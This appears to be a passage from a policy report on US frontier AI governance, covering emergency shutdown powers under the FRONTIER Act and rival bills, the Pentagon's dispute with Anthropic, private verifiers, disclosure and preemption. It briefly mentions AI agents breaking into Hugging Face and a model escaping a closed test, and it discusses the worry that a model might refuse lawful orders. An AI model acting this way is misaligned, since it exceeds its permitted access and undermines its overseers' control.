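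A citizens' assembly has the best claim to represent ordinary people, provided the organisers select its members by lot and not from volunteers. It can be permanent, and the Collective Intelligence Project cites Belgium's standing citizens' council as an effective and popular example. An assembly is better suited to broad questions, such as whether discrimination should count as a systemic risk, than to following a technical text through four rounds of drafting.

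Funded advocates can do that detailed work, but they represent a cause more reliably than they represent the public. Seats are useful mainly for the information that comes with them, which is why the missing minutes mattered so much in the EU. California's working groups may be similarly limited, since they only advise. Tripartism comes closest to passing all three parts of the test because it combines a seat, full information and a right to enforce.

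If a government could afford only one improvement to a process like the EU's, it would probably achieve most by funding civil society groups, which could already comment on drafts but lacked the staff to do it well. The funding would achieve more if the government also published what developers said in their private meetings, which costs almost nothing. A right to sue becomes more valuable once the rules are strict enough to be worth enforcing.

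## Who has the final say, and what limits that power?

Better funding and a right to sue would give the public more influence over the rules, but in the United States the developer usually still decides whether to train, use or release a model. Anthropic used that freedom to slow down in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

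The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). It estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals haven't agreed to wait. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix its security, but the company can end it whenever it likes.

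In a letter to the frontier laboratories, state lawmakers including Scott Wiener called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties would verify. The framework would still depend on the companies' consent, and only a public authority could stop a company that left the agreement and continued development.

*Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes Lori Trahan's complaint that "no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong". The government has intervened anyway, with the emergency order that led Anthropic to shut down two of its models. Several bills would replace such improvised action with a defined power to intervene.

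### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July bill has the most detailed version. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover development and internal use as well as release, and it would apply to frontier developers of every size. It would work as follows:

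1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding.
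4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer requests a hearing on 11 March. The ruling is due by 10 April, and the provisional order lapses on 15 April. If the Secretary issues a final order that day, the model can stay off until 14 July without a renewal.

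The Secretary could issue a narrow order that bans one use of a model or allows it only with certain safeguards. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by making a copy with small changes. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and someone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

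A developer couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, unless it argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the provisional order lapsed, the developer might never get an ordinary court review, although the Secretary couldn't issue another order on the same facts. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. A lawsuit wouldn't automatically suspend the order. The court would uphold a lawful and reasonable order even if the judge would have decided differently.

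The main weakness is the trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a "present or impending catastrophic risk" without saying how likely the catastrophe must be, so one Secretary might act on a 1% chance while another might wait for 50%.

### Other plans for a shutdown power

On 19 November 2026 Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, another bipartisan House bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors promise due process and are still seeking advice on the text.

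A Senate draft may go further by letting the government block a release even when there is no emergency. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the draft with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would also have a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had not agreed on how much power to give the government.

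Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that California Governor Newsom's recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

| Proposal | Who could act | When | Main check described so far |
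|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Time limits, a hearing, and court review of final orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Department of Homeland Security | A system could cause catastrophic harm | Consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Senate draft, September | Federal government | A highly capable model is judged unsafe | Challenge in federal court |
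| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Due process, with details to follow |
| California recommendations, November | State of California | Emergency | The legislature must first pass a law |

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence would justify an order. It also points out that a shutdown power is of little use if nobody has tested the procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their most powerful systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Those controls would not work on copies of a model whose weights the public had already downloaded.

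### Speed against error and misuse

The best argument for letting an official act before a court does is that AI systems can cause damage within hours, while a mistaken order mostly costs money. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within three days. If they had been attacking hospitals, even a fast hearing would probably have come too late.

A rough calculation shows when a pause is worth that money. A company with revenue of $5 billion over 36 months earns about $205 million in 45 days. If an order stops all of that revenue, the pause is worth the loss when it has more than about a 20% chance of preventing a disaster that would cost $1 billion, the bill's minimum for property damage. For a $100 billion disaster, a chance of about 0.2% is enough. The calculation leaves out deaths, which strengthen the case for acting, and losses to customers, which weaken it. For example, a hospital that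 uses the model to find flaws in its computers would lose that protection during the pause.

The Secretary is more likely to make mistakes without expert support. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but wouldn't need that official's agreement. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order, but only if the Commerce Department had published relevant methods. A provisional order would never require one.

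Political misuse is harder to guard against, because the president can fire the Secretary at will. A president could press for an order against a company that had criticised the administration, or block one against a company that had supported it. Moving the power to an independent commission would protect against this less than it once would have, because the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026.

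Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, but the bill requires the Secretary to publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions. A company could therefore be under a provisional order for six weeks without the public knowing. Congress could require the Secretary to disclose the existence of a provisional order within a few days and let a court review the order after, say, ten days. These changes would reduce the danger of misuse without slowing the initial response.

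The bill would give developers one unusual protection by making Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason could use a different law, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger government systems, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

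Anthropic has won one court challenge over being designated a supply chain risk and lost another. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the two designations rested on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

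The majority on the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The argument is serious because Anthropic trains Claude and shapes what it will refuse to do. An officer who relied on the model in an operation would need to know that it wouldn't refuse a lawful order, and might have no way to check beforehand. Voters also can't remove Anthropic's managers the way they can remove a government whose military policy they dislike. The problem would remain even if the company's intentions were excellent, and another supplier might impose conditions that most Americans would like much less.

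The government could have dealt with much of this risk by buying a different model. If it labels a supplier a security risk because of the supplier's public statements, other companies learn that they can be punished for criticizing the government. That matters especially for frontier AI because outsiders depend on developers and their employees for warnings about dangerous models. The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, because an official can have a genuine security concern and still use the wrong means to address it.

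The dispute weakens the case for trusting either side with the final say. It also suggests that court review may protect a company less than the FRONTIER Act's procedure implies, because judges often defer to the government on national security. Congress could help by requiring officials to show that no narrower measure, such as switching suppliers, would address the concern.

California has prepared for similar conflicts. A state order lets California "separate the procurement authorization process from the federal government's if needed", so the state could keep buying from a company that the federal government had blacklisted. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) called this a clear shot at the Pentagon.

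### How much power a private verifier can have

Giving the final say to a private verifier would avoid some of these political risks, but the US Constitution limits when the government can do this. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, with the agreement of miners' representatives, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers could use public power against their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

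The law still distinguishes between proposing and deciding. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. A private company prepares the financial projections used to set the charges that pay for the fund. The majority found this acceptable because the company is subordinate to the Federal Communications Commission, which can revise the projections. The projections take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days, so the government doesn't always have to actively approve a private body's work.

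Private bodies face more legal difficulty when they punish someone before a government official has reviewed the case. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The court found that the firm would probably win its constitutional argument. Appeals courts have also disagreed over whether a private horse-racing regulator can enforce its own rules, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider those cases in light of *Consumers' Research*.

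The July FRONTIER Act is probably on safe ground because a public official, not the IVO, would decide whether to stop a model. The IVO would assess the developer, report to the Under Secretary and refer an imminent danger to the Commerce Secretary. The IVO's recommendations could still embarrass the developer.

A stronger law might forbid a developer to release a model without an IVO's certificate. If the IVO refused, the developer could lose months of sales without any official having reviewed the decision, and it would argue that this was too much like FINRA's expulsion of Alpine. The government would have some good replies. An IVO would have to be independent of the industry, so unlike the coal producers, it would not be regulating its competitors. A refusal would also block one model but leave the company in business. And American workplace safety rules already require private laboratories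 to certify some electrical equipment. However, a manufacturer turned away by one laboratory can try another, and giving AI developers the same choice could let them shop for a lenient verifier.

Congress could reduce the legal risk by making the IVO's refusal temporary. The developer would hold the model back for ten days, for example, while the Under Secretary reviewed the evidence and decided whether to confirm the refusal. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reaches a compatible view on policy grounds. It argues that the government should provide independent checks at first and could gradually hand them over to approved private bodies, but must keep the authority to act when those bodies fail.

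The government's review of the private verifier's decisions would have to be substantive. An Under Secretary with three specialists would probably confirm almost everything, so the verifier would have the final say in practice. A court might accept that arrangement, as the 14-day rule in *Consumers' Research* suggests, but it would protect neither the public nor the developer well.

### Free-speech challenges to disclosure

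Officials and verifiers need information to make good decisions, but laws that force companies to publish it may be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has fairly wide freedom to require businesses to give customers purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion.

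Two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show how limits on the state's power to compel speech could affect AI. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful content. In both cases, the court thought the state was making companies give their views on controversial speech.

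A developer could make a similar argument against SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is partly a matter of opinion, and experts disagree. Roll Call reports that the industry group NetChoice, which brought the case about children, has criticised the June draft of the federal bill for its "aggressive auditing regime" and for data-sharing rules that might expose trade secrets.

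The state has a stronger argument here than it had in the social media cases, because a safety framework mostly describes what a company does to test and secure its product, not what it thinks of other people's speech. xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That ruling concerned a different kind of disclosure, so it offers only limited support for a duty to publish risk assessments.

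A duty to report that a model escaped from a closed test on a particular day would be easier to defend in court than a duty to publish a forecast of how likely the model is to cause a disaster, because the report is factual and the forecast is much more open to dispute. Lawmakers could separate these duties so that a court could strike down one and leave the rest. They could also have developers send their most contestable judgements to officials in confidence, though the ruling on children's safety suggests that even reports to the government can raise a free-speech problem.

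If a court struck down the FRONTIER Act's disclosure duties, its ban on similar state laws would probably survive. The July text does not make the ban depend on the duties, and courts usually try to preserve the valid parts of a law. The country could be left with neither state nor federal disclosure rules.

### One national rule or stronger state laws

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has divided supporters of AI regulation more than almost any other subject. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for national AI standards and told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws. The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) reports his reason as being that excessive state regulation was stifling the industry. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the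 task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. That is why the administration also wants Congress to act.

The White House warns of "a fragmented patchwork of state regulations" in its legislative recommendations, quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. There is a good case for a national rule on frontier models. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and a single federal office could build more expertise than fifty state ones. If California sets the strictest rule and developers follow it everywhere, Californian legislators in effect govern Texans who never voted for them.

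However, state laws differ less than this argument implies. The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois follow the same pattern, and a company that met the strictest duties in each would have little trouble complying with all three. The more serious problem would arise later if many states adopted incompatible tests or each demanded its own audit.

Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, while three states have. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" testing different approaches. Illinois, for instance, will be the first of the three to require yearly outside audits, and other lawmakers can see how well the audits work. States can also still enforce their own laws if a president doesn't staff the federal office or doesn't want to enforce federal law.

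The June draft of the federal bill would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought this sweeping ban would make it do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

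The July text is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risk
- outside audits and verification
- incident reporting

States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children, apply general laws and decide what AI to buy. Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill after this change, according to Capitol Releases.

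A state might argue that the word "new" protects laws already in force. Lori Trahan's summary indicates that the clause is meant to cover them, naming SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws it is aimed at. California's voluntary scheme for verifiers would probably survive, since it doesn't oblige developers to do anything. A state shutdown power might also survive, because it isn't one of the three areas. Section 8's rule that only the Commerce Secretary may act binds federal officials, not governors. A developer would still argue that a state order conflicted with the federal scheme, and the bill doesn't settle that question.

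The bill's timing is a clearer defect. The ban on state laws has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Developers would then have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework and hire a compliance auditor. During that year, California could no longer enforce its own framework requirement, even if the federal one had not yet taken effect.

Trahan's November revision would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, according to Bureau of AI. The SAFE AI Act takes the same approach, and Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". This meets one of the demands in the letter that ARI and nineteen other organisations sent to the Senate. Trahan's change may also make the bill harder to pass. Its lead Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered the July version as uniform national rules that would avoid a patchwork of state laws, Ripon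 Advance reported. Stan writes that the Senate draft would override state AI laws.

A compromise could make preemption depend on whether the federal system is working. Congress could displace a state's audit law only once licensed verifiers were at work, and its incident-reporting law only once the federal office was receiving and investigating reports. If the office later lost its funding or stopped enforcing the rules, the state laws would apply again. Developers would have one set of rules for as long as the federal government enforced it, which would give them a reason to lobby for an effective federal office.
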